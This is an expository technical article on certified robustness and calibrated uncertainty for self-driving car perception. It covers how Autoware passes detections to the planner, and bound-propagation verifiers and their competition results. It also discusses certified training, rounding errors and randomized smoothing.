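# Certified robustness and calibrated uncertainty in self-driving perception, and how planners can use them

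## What a planner receives from perception and what a guarantee can promise

Certified robustness and calibrated uncertainty are two ways of bounding a neural network's mistakes. A robustness certificate is a proof that the network's output keeps some property, such as the label "stop sign", for every version of the input within a stated set. A network is calibrated when the probabilities it attaches to its outputs match how often those outputs are right. Both matter to self-driving cars because neural networks do most of the cars' perception, turning camera images and laser measurements into a list of the objects around the vehicle. A separate program, the planner, uses that list to compute a path and a speed. The planner usually has no access to the images, so if the list omits a pedestrian, it may compute a path through her.

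### One pedestrian, from sensor to planner

The classical design is a chain of modules. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes it as follows: perception detects objects and estimates their positions and velocities, prediction forecasts their motion over the next several seconds, planning computes a trajectory, and control turns the trajectory into steering, throttle and braking. The main alternative is end-to-end driving, in which engineers train the modules jointly and learned signals flow between them. *To New Beginnings* (2025), a survey of perception software, describes a compromise in which a single module does detection, tracking and prediction. Guarantees are easiest to state for the chain, because a bounding box or a velocity has a physical meaning and testers can compare it with ground truth.

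Autoware, an open-source driving system, publishes its internal interfaces, so we can trace one obstacle through the system. Suppose a pedestrian steps off the kerb 40 metres ahead. The cameras record her as a patch of pixels. The LiDAR, a scanner that measures distance with laser pulses, returns a small cluster of points.

Autoware's *Perception component reference implementation design* describes the default set-up of version 2.0.0, in which LiDAR points go to CenterPoint, a neural network that covers a square extending 76.8 m from the car in each direction. For each candidate object, the network outputs a box (position, size and heading), a class and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Candidates that score below 0.35 are discarded, so the remaining output in this channel does not distinguish a pedestrian who scored 0.34 from empty road.

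A second channel uses no neural network. It removes the ground and anything that matches a stored map from the LiDAR points, then groups the remaining points into clusters. Each cluster has a position and an outline but no class. A filter then keeps only the clusters on the lanes, so this channel too may omit someone still standing on the pavement.

The tracker then links boxes from successive frames, gives each object an identity number and estimates its velocity. Under the *Object* message definition in the Robot Operating System (ROS), software may assume a valid pose and shape for an object that a sensor has merely detected, but a valid velocity and acceleration only once a tracker has matched it over several scans. Autoware's tracker accepts up to twelve detection channels, and a settings file determines how much of each one it uses. For example, a cluster can start a new track, but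 the tracker ignores its size and orientation. The tracker publishes its output on a timer, ten times a second. If a detector's result is late or missing, it publishes an extrapolation of the old track.

Prediction then adds paths that the pedestrian might follow. The finished message, which Autoware's *Perception* interface page sets out field by field, contains for each object:

- a probability that the object exists
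- one or more class labels, each with a probability
- position, velocity and acceleration, each with a covariance (a matrix that describes how large the errors are likely to be and how they vary together)
- predicted paths, each with a single confidence value
- a shape

The message has no covariance for the shape or for the points along a predicted path. It also has no field for the age of the last real measurement, so a planner cannot tell directly whether a position is fresh or extrapolated.

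Besides the objects, the planner receives traffic-light states, a grid that marks blind spots, and obstacle points. The points can reveal an object that no detector can classify, because it still reflects laser light. However, Autoware's *Perception component design* deliberately leaves grass, water splashes, smoke, newspapers and plastic bags out of them. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) also lists the vehicle's location and the map among the planner's usual inputs.

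The pixels, most of the points, and every candidate detection under the cut-off never reach the planner. In *New perception architecture*, a forum thread on Autoware's message types, developers debated whether object messages should include raw sensor data. One reply said that without it, the receiving modules must trust the earlier ones to filter correctly, and all remaining uncertainty has to fit into the covariance and the class quality. Later modules often discard even that. Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* that most trajectory predictors do not use uncertainty from the steps before them. They compare Trajectron++, which takes only an object's state, with HAICU, which has the same core but also takes the object's class probabilities. If a detector gives 0.55 to "pedestrian" and 0.45 to "cyclist",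 Trajectron++ cannot use the 0.45.

### The errors that matter

Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021), in *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, divide the uncertainty in an object list into existence (whether anything is there), state (where it is and how fast it is moving) and classification. A missed object is the most obvious failure, because the planner has nothing to avoid. Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues (2021), in *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach*, treat a false or "ghost" object as a comfort problem because it causes needless braking. That seems to understate the danger, since a car that brakes hard on a motorway for no reason could be hit from behind. Hoss and colleagues report the more careful view that some ghosts are highly relevant to safety and others are not, which makes a false-alarm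 rate alone hard to interpret.

Buerkle and colleagues treat a position error of about 1 m as typically critical, because it can put a car in the wrong lane or a pedestrian on the wrong side of the kerb. An object that appears too close makes the planner more cautious, but one that appears too far away can leave the car too little distance to brake. If a box covers a lorry's cab but omits its trailer, the planner treats the space occupied by the trailer as free. For speed errors, their benchmark is about 3 m/s, roughly the difference between a standing and a moving pedestrian. Misclassifying an object degrades the forecast of its motion, since cyclists and pedestrians move differently.

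A detection can also be correct in every field but arrive too late to be useful. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 1.4 m between consecutive tracker outputs and 7 m during half a second without a detection.

To count any of these errors, a tester must first decide which predicted box belongs to which real object. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the overlap of two boxes divided by the total area or volume they cover together. Viewed from above, if a car is 4 m long and 2 m wide and a predicted box of the same size sits 1 m too far forward, the overlap is 3 × 2 = 6 m², the union is 8 + 8 − 6 = 10 m², and the IoU is 0.6. If the box is instead 1 m too far to one side, the overlap falls to 4 m², the union grows to 12 m², and the IoU is 0.33.

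Hoss and colleagues give 50% IoU and a distance of 2 m between centres as examples of matching thresholds. Under the IoU rule, the sideways box fails to match, so it counts as both a missed car and a false detection. Under the distance rule, it is a correct detection with a position error. The IoU is also the same whether the box is 1 m too near or 1 m too far, although only the second error is likely to hurt anyone.

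Many detectors also use IoU to remove duplicate boxes. They propose dozens of overlapping boxes for one object, then apply non-maximum suppression, which keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every other box whose IoU with it exceeds a threshold, and repeats the procedure on the remaining boxes. This can also delete a correct box around a second object. Suppose two pedestrians walk side by side, and each fills an image box 40 pixels wide and 100 high, with one box 10 pixels to the right of the other. The IoU of the boxes is 3,000 / 5,000 = 0.6, so with a threshold of 0.5, only one pedestrian's box is kept. Because the procedure compares boxes with one another, a tiny change in one score can alter which boxes remain, and a proof about the network's raw outputs does not automatically extend to the final list.

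### Noise and ignorance

A detector can be unsure for two reasons. Sometimes the measurements are ambiguous because a pedestrian is far off, rain scatters the laser light, or a parked van hides her legs. This is aleatoric uncertainty. More training images would not remove it, though a better sensor or a few more frames might. In other cases the measurements are clear but show something unlike anything in the training data, such as a person carrying a sheet of plywood. This is epistemic uncertainty, and training on similar examples reduces it.

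A common way to separate the two is to train several networks on the same task and compare their answers. If each network gives an estimate and a variance, then

total variance = average of the networks' variances + variance of their estimates.

The average of the networks' predicted variances represents noise, and the variance between their distance estimates represents lack of data. Suppose three networks place an obstacle at 29, 30 and 31 m, each with a standard deviation of 2 m. The noise term is 4 m² and the disagreement is about 0.7 m². If they instead estimate 20, 30 and 40 m, each with a standard deviation of 1 m, the noise term is only 1 m² but the disagreement is about 67 m². A planner that receives a single covariance cannot tell whether noise or disagreement dominates. Waiting for another frame may help in the first case but probably not in the second. The method can also miss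 errors, because networks trained on the same data can agree and all be wrong.

### Perturbation sets and verifiers

A certificate needs an exact statement of which inputs it covers. That is the perturbation set, and most research uses a ball around a given image x₀:

B(x₀, ε) = {x : ‖x − x₀‖ₚ ≤ ε}.

*Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) uses this definition for adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker alters slightly to cause a wrong output. The radius ε limits the size of the change, and p determines how to measure it. For the l∞ ball, the size is the largest change to any single pixel value. For the l2 ball, it is the Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020) illustrates this with two pixel values, where the l∞ ball is a square and the l2 ball is a circle.

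The two balls allow different changes to an image. A 32 by 32 pixel colour crop of a traffic sign has 3,072 values, which software usually scales to run from 0 to 1. An l∞ ball of radius 8/255 allows every value to shift by up to 8 brightness levels out of 255. If all of them shift by 8, the change has an l2 length of about 1.74, so an l2 ball of radius 0.5 excludes it. That l2 ball does, however, allow a single value to change by half the full range. Neither ball includes the change a small sticker can make. Turning a 5 by 5 pixel square from black to white changes 75 values by 1 each, which gives an l∞ size of 1 and an l2 length of about 8.7.

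With the set fixed, certification becomes a minimisation problem. For a classifier with true class y and any rival class y′, let

m = min over x in B(x₀, ε) of [score of y at x − score of y′ at x].

If m is positive for every rival, no image in the set changes the answer. A verifier is a tool that tries to prove this. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) gives the standard definitions of soundness and completeness. A proof method is sound if everything it proves is true, so an unsound verifier can miss violations. It is complete if it can prove everything that is true, so an incomplete verifier raises false alarms.

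Most practical verifiers are incomplete. Li and colleagues note that exact verification is NP-complete. In practice, computing time can rise steeply as networks grow, so many tools compute a lower bound on m instead. If the true m is 0.3, a bound of 0.1 proves the property, but a looser bound of −0.2 does not, and the tool returns "not verified" for an image that is in fact safe. A sound verifier's failure to prove a property is therefore evidence of danger only if the verifier is also complete.

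### Four promises

People use the word "guarantee" for at least four different statements about perception.

| Promise | What it quantifies over | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive certificate: the property holds for every input in a set | All inputs in the perturbation set around one given input | Inputs outside the set; whether the original answer was correct; any later step that the proof does not include |
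| Probabilistic certificate: the same, with high probability | The same set, plus the random samples that the method itself draws | The same gaps; also the original network, if the proof concerns a noise-averaged version of it |
| Coverage: a predicted set contains the truth in a chosen share of cases | Random cases drawn like the calibration data | Any particular case or subgroup; roads and weather unlike the calibration data; whether the set is small enough to use |
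| Calibration: stated probabilities match frequencies | Groups of predictions with the same stated probability | Any particular prediction; objects for which the detector reported nothing; whether the probabilities separate easy cases from hard ones |

The percentages cause most of the confusion. When a probabilistic certificate holds "with 99.9% confidence", the remaining 0.1% is the chance that the method's own random sampling produces a wrong certificate, not the share of pedestrians that the detector misses. Li and colleagues define this randomness as independent of the input. The 90% coverage that conformal prediction obtains from errors on held-out data does concern pedestrians, but only on average. If a fifth of the cases occur at night, a method can reach 90% overall with 95% coverage by day and 70% at night.

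A calibrated score of 0.9 instead means that nine in ten boxes with that score are real. Shah and colleagues apply the same idea to motion, where calibration means that the share of true futures inside a predicted region matches the probability stated for that region. A detector can be perfectly calibrated and still useless for driving, for example if it assigns 0.3 to every candidate box when 30% of them contain an object. A field named "existence probability" is also not necessarily calibrated.

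Researchers know the true labels of their test inputs, so they can report certified accuracy, the share of those inputs on which the model is right and provably stays right under small pixel changes. A moving car has no true label to compare with, so a certificate computed while driving can show that the answer "no pedestrian" is stable under those changes, but the answer may still be wrong.

All four promises also apply in much the same way to a parked car two lanes away and a child at the kerb. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026) proposes testing instead whether resolving a given uncertainty would change the plan. If the position intervals for the child and the car are both 4 m wide, resolving the child's position may change the plan while resolving the car's may not, although both intervals satisfy the same coverage promise.

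## Proofs by bound propagation for traffic-sign networks and object detectors

To certify an image classifier, a verifier needs a lower bound on the margin m, the smallest lead that the true class keeps over any other class across the perturbation set. Checking every image individually is infeasible. Even if each of the 3,072 values in a 32 by 32 pixel colour crop could take only three levels, there would be more than 10^1,465 images. Bound propagation instead starts from the range of each input value and computes, layer by layer, a range that is guaranteed to contain the network's output.

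### Intervals and straight lines

Many of the networks that verifiers handle alternate between affine layers and ReLU (rectified linear unit) layers. An affine layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, sums the results and adds a constant. A ReLU layer replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged.

Interval bound propagation (IBP) carries a minimum and a maximum through each layer. If x lies between x_min and x_max, an affine layer z = Wx + b has the bounds

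z_min = W⁺x_min + W⁻x_max + b

z_max = W⁺x_max + W⁻x_min + b

where W⁺ contains the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones. Le, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*, use these formulas on a network that reconstructs images sent by radio. The formulas treat the two signs separately because a negative weight gives its smallest product when its input is largest. For a ReLU layer, the bounds are simply ReLU(z_min) and ReLU(z_max).

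When x is between 0.4 and 0.6 in the tiny network y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), the first term lies in [0.4, 0.6]. In the second term, x − 0.5 lies in [−0.1, 0.1], so the term lies in [0, 0.1]. IBP subtracts the largest second term from the smallest first term to get a lower bound of 0.3 on y, and the smallest second term from the largest first term to get an upper bound of 0.6.

The true range is [0.4, 0.5]. Up to x = 0.5, the second term is zero and y equals x; beyond that, both terms rise together and y stays at 0.5. The IBP range is too wide because the method ignores that both terms contain the same x. A result of 0.3 would need x = 0.4 in one term and x = 0.6 in the other. If safety required y to stay above 0.35, IBP could not prove that it does, even though it does. The excess width tends to grow with every layer, and Le and colleagues note that in deep networks the bounds often become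 useless.

Linear relaxation keeps the connection to x. CROWN, a method from 2018, and its relatives bound each neuron from below and above by straight-line functions of the input. Affine layers are already linear, and so is a ReLU whose input never changes sign. If the input z of a ReLU ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, the method uses

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any slope α between 0 and 1.

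In the example, z = x − 0.5, l = −0.1 and u = 0.1, so the upper line is 0.5z + 0.05. Substituting it into y gives

y ≥ x − [0.5(x − 0.5) + 0.05] = 0.5x + 0.2,

which is at least 0.4 over the whole range. For the upper bound, y ≤ x − α(x − 0.5), and with α = 1 the right-hand side is exactly 0.5. The result is [0.4, 0.5], the true range.

The upper bound on y in the example is 0.6 − 0.1α, so with a slope of α = 0 it is 0.6, no better than IBP. DeepPoly, a close relative of CROWN, sets α to 0 or 1, whichever leaves the smaller area between the two lines. Here the areas are equal, so DeepPoly could choose the worse slope. α-CROWN instead adjusts the slopes by gradient descent, which in this example raises α to 1 and gives the exact bound of 0.5. Bounds are rarely exact in a network with thousands of ReLUs, since every relaxed neuron can loosen the bound.

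The perturbation set enters in the last step. Once the method has traced the lines back to the input, the bound on the output is a linear function a·x + c. Its maximum over a ball of radius ε around the image x₀ is

a·x₀ + c + ε‖a‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

For an l∞ ball, ‖a‖_q is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and for an l2 ball it is their Euclidean length. If all 3,072 coefficients were 0.01, an l∞ ball of radius 8/255 could move the bound by 0.96 and an l2 ball of radius 0.5 could move it by 0.28. A lead of 0.5 at x₀ would exceed the l2 change but not the l∞ change.

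### Splitting the hard cases

When the bounds are too loose to settle a property, branch and bound divides the problem into smaller ones. In the example, the loose bounds come from a ReLU whose input changes sign at x = 0.5. On [0.4, 0.5] the ReLU outputs zero, so y = x. On [0.5, 0.6] it outputs x − 0.5, so y = 0.5. Each half is linear, so the verifier needs no relaxation.

With n ReLUs that may change sign, there are up to 2ⁿ such pieces, which is more than a million for n = 20. To avoid splitting them all, a verifier computes a bound for each piece that is quick to compute, discards the pieces that the bound proves safe, and splits only the rest. The search ends if it finds a counterexample, which is an input that breaks the property. The method is complete for ReLU networks, meaning that with unlimited time it finds either a proof or a counterexample, but in practice many searches hit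 a time limit first.

### From box edges to overlap

A detector's output includes boxes, so a proof must show that a predicted box still matches the real object. If bound propagation gives a range for each of the box's four edges, the verifier must then compute a lower bound on the IoU between the predicted box and the true one.

A quick bound uses two extreme boxes. The inner box has every edge at its innermost position, so every possible prediction contains it. The outer box has every edge at its outermost position, so it contains every possible prediction. If G is the area of the true box, I the overlap of the true box with the inner box, and A the area of the outer box, then

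IoU ≥ I / (G + A − I).

Suppose a pedestrian's true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and each predicted edge can lie up to 4 pixels to either side of the true edge. The inner box measures 32 by 92 pixels, so I = 2,944. The outer box measures 48 by 108, so A = 5,184. The bound is 2,944 / 6,240 = 0.47, which is too low to prove a match at a threshold of 0.5.

However, no real box can be the smallest and the largest at once. While the boxes overlap, the IoU falls whenever an edge moves away from the true edge in either direction, so in the worst case each edge is at one end of its range, which leaves only 16 combinations to check. The lowest IoU among them is 0.74, with all four edges moved inwards, and this is high enough to prove the match. For a planner, the edge ranges are probably more useful than the IoU, since they show how far the object might extend into the car's path.

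Even with good overlap bounds, a detector is much harder to verify than a classifier. A classifier for 43 kinds of traffic sign has 42 margins to check per image. YOLO ("You Only Look Once") detectors propose all their boxes in a single pass. A small version that researchers use as a verification benchmark proposes 845 candidate boxes, five for each cell of a 13 by 13 grid, and each box has 25 numbers.

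The confidence threshold adds a complication because a box whose score can range from 0.30 to 0.45 may or may not pass a cut-off of 0.35. With ten such boxes, there are 1,024 possible lists of boxes to pass to the next step.

Non-maximum suppression adds another complication. In the earlier example of two pedestrians walking side by side, only the higher-scoring box was kept. If the left box can score anywhere from 0.75 to 0.85 and the right one from 0.72 to 0.84, either could score higher. To guarantee that the left box is kept, it is enough to show that each other box either always scores lower or always overlaps it by less than the deletion threshold. The overlap test requires an upper bound on IoU, whereas matching a box to the ground truth requires a lower bound. The 845 candidates form 356,590 pairs, and slightly loose bounds can leave many of those comparisons undecided.

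### What verifiers have solved

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) tests verifiers each year on machines of equal cost. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report the results of seven tools in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The winner was α,β-CROWN, which combines optimised linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor.

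The table gives its results on four benchmarks related to driving. The last three time limits are averages from the following year's budgets, listed in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). These benchmarks had the same numbers of instances in both years.

| Benchmark | Network | What varies | Time limit | Proven | Counterexample | Unsolved |
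|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters | Every pixel of an image 30, 48 or 64 pixels square, by up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 | 8 min | 0 | 43 | 2 |
| Small YOLO detector | YOLOv2 with a much smaller core | Pixels of a 52 by 52 image | 5 min | 61 | 0 | 11 |
| CCTSDB traffic-sign detector | About 100,000 parameters | Two numbers | 6 min | 11 | 28 | 0 |
| Distance to a vehicle in generated images | 0.5 to 68 million parameters | Five numbers | 17 min | 9 | 12 | 0 |

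The traffic-sign result reveals a weakness in the networks, not the verifier. Their weights are almost all +1 or −1, a format that saves memory and energy, and they classify between 82% and 96% of German test signs correctly. Each radius had nine of the 45 instances, and only two instances overall remained unsolved, so at least seven of the nine at the smallest radius (presumably one brightness level out of 255) had a counterexample. A counterexample is an actual image that anyone can run through the network, so loose bounds cannot explain these failures.

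The YOLO result looks much better, partly because the developers trained that network on adversarial examples and partly because the property is modest, requiring only that at least one box still identify the object with a score above a threshold. The check also covers only the network's raw output, before non-maximum suppression. The benchmark's description mentions bounded perturbations but doesn't give their size.

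Another tool, NNV, scored 71 out of 72 on the same benchmark, but some of the 71 may not be proofs because NNV has a mode that uses conformal prediction and gives only probabilistic guarantees. On a separate benchmark of 200 image-classification instances, NNV returned "proven" for 190. When the organisers allowed for rounding differences of one millionth, they counted 19 of those answers as wrong.

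The two benchmarks that α,β-CROWN solved completely were probably easier because few of their inputs vary. In the distance benchmark, one network generates a camera image from a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and a second network estimates the distance from the image. The proof therefore covers a range of scenes instead of a ball of pixel changes, but only scenes that the generator can produce. Le and colleagues found a similar benefit in their radio application, where they certified 19 cases when they gave every received value its own interval and 192 when they described the disturbance by the one rotation that causes it.

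Physical changes can still be hard to cover. The competition's MetaRoom benchmark covers camera movement in an indoor scene. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, settled all 100 instances and proved 97. However, the movements are as small as 0.00025 degrees or a hundredth of a millimetre, a distance a car at 50 km/h travels in less than a microsecond.

Image size is another obstacle. A 52 by 52 colour image has 8,112 values, while a full-HD camera image has about 6.2 million. The time limits for these proofs are also set in minutes per image, whereas Autoware's tracker publishes ten times a second. For now, the proofs are better suited to tests before release than to checks while driving. Researchers have also used CROWN to study a steering network in CARLA, a driving simulator.

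Even when a verifier's method is sound on paper, its code can have bugs. SoundnessBench, which comes from the team that built α,β-CROWN, contributed 50 instances to the 2025 competition. All of them contain hidden counterexamples, so any "proven" answer is probably a bug. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, while the runner-up, NeuralSAT, returned "proven" for 12 instances and CORA, a tool from Munich, for 18. α,β-CROWN had an advantage because its own team made the benchmark, but the other tools' wrong answers are still a problem for anyone relying on a single verifier.

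In 2026, the organisers moved the YOLO and traffic-sign classification benchmarks from the optional track to the regular track, which is for benchmarks that at least half of the participants vote for. α,β-CROWN won again, and vibecheck came second. Researchers at Stony Brook University produced vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. If verifiers become this quick to write, independent checks of their answers will matter more.

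### Verifying the whole YOLO pipeline

Liu, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline*, extend verification to the final list of boxes. They consider object disappearance, in which a small change to the image makes the detector miss a real object. Their framework has three steps:

1. Estimate the range of the network's outputs under a chosen distribution of perturbations.
2. Formally verify non-maximum suppression for all outputs within those ranges.
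3. Refine the result repeatedly to remove slack.

The guarantee is probabilistic because the first step estimates the output ranges. Bound propagation gives ranges that contain the outputs for every input in the perturbation set, but estimated ranges may exclude a few rare outputs. The proof for non-maximum suppression applies to an image only if all its scores and box edges fall inside the estimated ranges.

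Random sampling can show, with high confidence, that few perturbations push a network's output outside a given range. Suppose engineers fix the range in advance, draw 6,905 random perturbations, and find that every output falls inside it. If one perturbation in 1,000 produced an output outside the range, the chance of this result would be 0.999^6,905, or about 0.1%. The engineers can therefore be 99.9% confident that fewer than one perturbation in 1,000 does so. This standard calculation does not depend on the size of the network, which makes sampling attractive for large detectors.

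Liu and colleagues report that their framework scales to practical YOLO models, needs far fewer samples than earlier methods for comparable guarantees, and gives tighter lower bounds on IoU. The framework is an advance over the VNN-COMP benchmark because it covers the list that the planner receives. The chosen distribution may fit random noise in a camera sensor well, but an attacker doesn't draw perturbations at random, and the harmful ones may be so rare that thousands of samples contain none.

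### Training networks that are easier to certify

Certified training makes proofs easier by changing the network. At each training step, IBP computes a lower bound on the margin of every training image across its perturbation set, and the training program adjusts the weights to raise that bound. The original version minimises

κ × ordinary loss + (1 − κ) × verified loss,

where the verified loss is the loss at the IBP bound. During training, κ falls from 1 to 0 while the perturbation set grows to its full size.

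Certified training generally lowers accuracy on unperturbed images. Ladner and colleagues report figures for state-of-the-art networks on two standard sets of small photographs, CIFAR-10 (10 classes) and TinyImageNet (200 classes). They verified each network with α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images, allowing up to 1,000 seconds per image.

| Dataset and l∞ radius | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
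|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

Conventionally trained networks routinely exceed 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Making a network certifiable therefore lowers its accuracy by at least several percentage points at a radius of 2/255, and by more than 30 at 8/255. Knowing that a label is stable is of little use to a planner if four labels in ten are wrong.

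Timeouts complicate the comparison between networks. At 2/255, the wide network has the lower certified accuracy, but if every image that timed out could be certified, it would reach 74.6% and the standard network 72.6%, so it is unclear which network is more robust. The table's 2,994 timeouts alone account for about 35 days of computing.

Developers can choose how much ordinary accuracy to give up for stronger certificates. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) used an automatic search to find the best trade-offs each training method can reach, instead of comparing one setting per method. SABR, which applies IBP to a smaller box around an adversarial example, generally does best when ordinary accuracy has priority. MTL-IBP, which mixes the verified loss with the loss on adversarial examples, gives stronger certificates. The paper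 also found that recent progress was smaller than earlier papers suggested, especially at larger radii. The best training methods still use IBP, even though its bounds are looser than CROWN's.

### Exact proofs and rounded arithmetic

All these proofs apply to a network that computes with exact real numbers. A car's computer rounds the result of nearly every operation, so the order of operations can affect the network's output. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, argue that verifiers therefore prove properties of the idealized network rather than the deployed one.

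They illustrate the problem with 2^53 + 1 − 2^53, which equals 1. In double precision, a common 64-bit number format, the next number after 2^53 is 2^53 + 2. If the computer works from left to right and rounds down, 2^53 + 1 becomes 2^53 and the result is 0. If it subtracts first, 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 gives 1. In single precision, the same problem occurs at 2^24.

A neural network adds long lists of numbers, and a graphics processor splits these sums among parallel units, so the order of addition may vary from run to run. Because rounding depends on that order, the same image can give slightly different outputs. More precise arithmetic in the verifier doesn't help, because the verifier would still bound the network as computed in exact arithmetic rather than the one running in the car. Szász and colleagues prove that a verifier can correctly bound the exact network and still fail to bound the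 deployed one. They also show that a network can behave quite differently once deployed, and that all the verifiers they tested could miss this.

For an ordinary network, rounding probably matters only when the margin is very small. Ladner and colleagues report that the organisers of the 2026 competition ran every counterexample in one fixed software environment. If the outputs missed the violation condition by no more than 0.0001, the organisers treated the difference as possible rounding error and did not penalise the tool. A certified margin of 0.1 is well above that tolerance, while a margin of 0.00001 is below it. But the tolerance is a convention for scoring a competition, and a safety argument would need a proven limit on the rounding error of the particular computer in the car. Szász and colleagues argue that such proofs take far more computation.

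One option is to use fixed-point arithmetic, which is easier to bound. It stores every number as a whole multiple of a small unit, and adding whole numbers gives the same total in any order, as long as the total fits in the available bits. A signed 8-bit integer can hold at most 127, so 127 + 1 overflows, and the designer must reserve enough bits for the largest possible sum.

Multiplication still requires rounding, but rounding to the nearest unit adds an error of at most half a unit each time. With a unit of 2^−16, a sum of 1,000 rounded products is off by less than 0.008. A verifier can carry this error through the later layers along with its other bounds. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as a way to get proofs that hold in practice, citing 2023 work by Lohar and colleagues. Fixed-point arithmetic solves the problem only if the car runs the same fixed-point version that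 the verifier checked.

Aircraft engineers have specified more precisely what must match. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025), from Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, describes a network at four levels of detail. The first gives only the mathematics, the second adds the number format, the third fixes the order of every operation, and the fourth fixes how the hardware carries out and rounds each one. If the trained and deployed versions match at the fourth level, their outputs are identical bit for bit.

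Exact replication is demanding, so they also allow a limited difference between the trained and deployed networks. Suppose a distance estimate may be wrong by at most 1 m and the trained network's largest error on the test data is 0.8 m. If the deployed network never differs from the trained one by more than 0.2 m on those data, it also meets the limit. This comparison preserves a test result, but a certificate covers every image in a perturbation set, including images outside the test data. To keep a certificate this way, engineers would need to bound the difference over the whole perturbation set.

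## Guarantees from adding random noise to the input

Randomized smoothing runs a network on many noisy copies of an input and takes the majority answer. Each answer's share of the votes changes only gradually as the input changes, so the method can certify a network of any size without analyzing its layers. Engineers can also sample the network exactly as the car runs it, including its rounding errors, although the computer's random numbers only approximate the noise the theory assumes.

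Liu and colleagues' YOLO check used random samples, so it could show only that harmful perturbations are rare. Smoothing also uses random noise, but a theorem extends the result to every perturbation within a certain radius, including any that an attacker chooses.

### From votes to a radius

Suppose a classifier labels an image of a traffic sign. Smoothing makes noisy copies of the image by adding a separate random number to each pixel value, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Let pA be the probability that the classifier labels a noisy copy "stop sign". As long as pA is above 0.5, "stop sign" is the majority answer, so to change that answer an attacker must alter the image enough to bring pA down to 0.5.

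The worst case is a classifier that answers "stop sign" on one side of a flat boundary and something else on the other. If the image lies at a distance d from the boundary, a noisy copy crosses it only when the noise in that one direction exceeds d. Hence

pA = Φ(d/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z. The attacker's shortest route is straight to the boundary, a distance of d, and solving for d gives the certified radius:

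R = σΦ⁻¹(pA).

Real networks have curved and irregular boundaries, but pA falls no faster with these than with a flat boundary. *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Curry and colleagues, 2020) uses the general rule that σΦ⁻¹(pA) changes by no more than the l2 size of the change to the image. Since this quantity is zero when pA = 0.5, its value at the original image is a safe radius.

With σ = 0.25 and pA = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(pA) is 2.33 and R is 0.58. A perturbation of size 0.25 can lower the share of "stop sign" answers to 91% at worst, and one of size 0.58 to 50%.

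Nobody can compute pA exactly for a large network, so the method estimates it by sampling. It runs the classifier on n noisy copies, counts how many it labels "stop sign", and computes a lower confidence bound from the binomial distribution. If the classifier labels 9,930 of 10,000 copies "stop sign", the bound is about 0.99 at 99.9% confidence. If it labels all n copies "stop sign", the bound is α^(1/n), where α is the accepted chance of error. For n = 10,000 and α = 0.001, the bound is 0.9993, so R cannot exceed 0.80 at this noise level, however good the classifier is.

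The certificate covers the smoothed classifier only. A car that runs the original classifier on the original image gets no guarantee from it.

### One grey level on a full camera image

A colour image of 1280 by 720 pixels has 2,764,800 values. Changing every value by one grey level out of 255, which no driver would notice, produces a perturbation with an l2 size of

√2,764,800 / 255 ≈ 6.5.

That is 11 times the radius of 0.58. The certificate would cover a one-level change in about 22,000 of the values, less than 1% of the image.

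Each noisy copy, by contrast, is at a distance of about 416 from the original. The network can be right on 99% of these copies because random noise rarely points in a harmful direction, but the certificate has to cover the worst direction.

Adding more noise doesn't solve the problem. Certifying a radius of 6.5 with pA = 0.99 would require σ = 2.8, almost three times the full range from black to white, and the network would have little left to recognise. The same radius covers a larger change per pixel in a smaller image. In a 32 by 32 pixel crop of a sign, changing every value by one level has a size of 0.22, so a radius of 0.58 covers a shift of more than two levels in every value.

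### Medians for box coordinates

A detector's box edges are numbers, so a majority vote over the noisy copies does not work for them. Averaging works poorly because a few extreme outputs can move the average a long way. Suppose the left edge of a box averages 640 pixels in an image 1,280 pixels wide. If we know only this average and the possible range, we can guarantee only that a perturbation of size σ will keep the average between 203 and 1,077, even if the edge is near 640 in almost every noisy copy.

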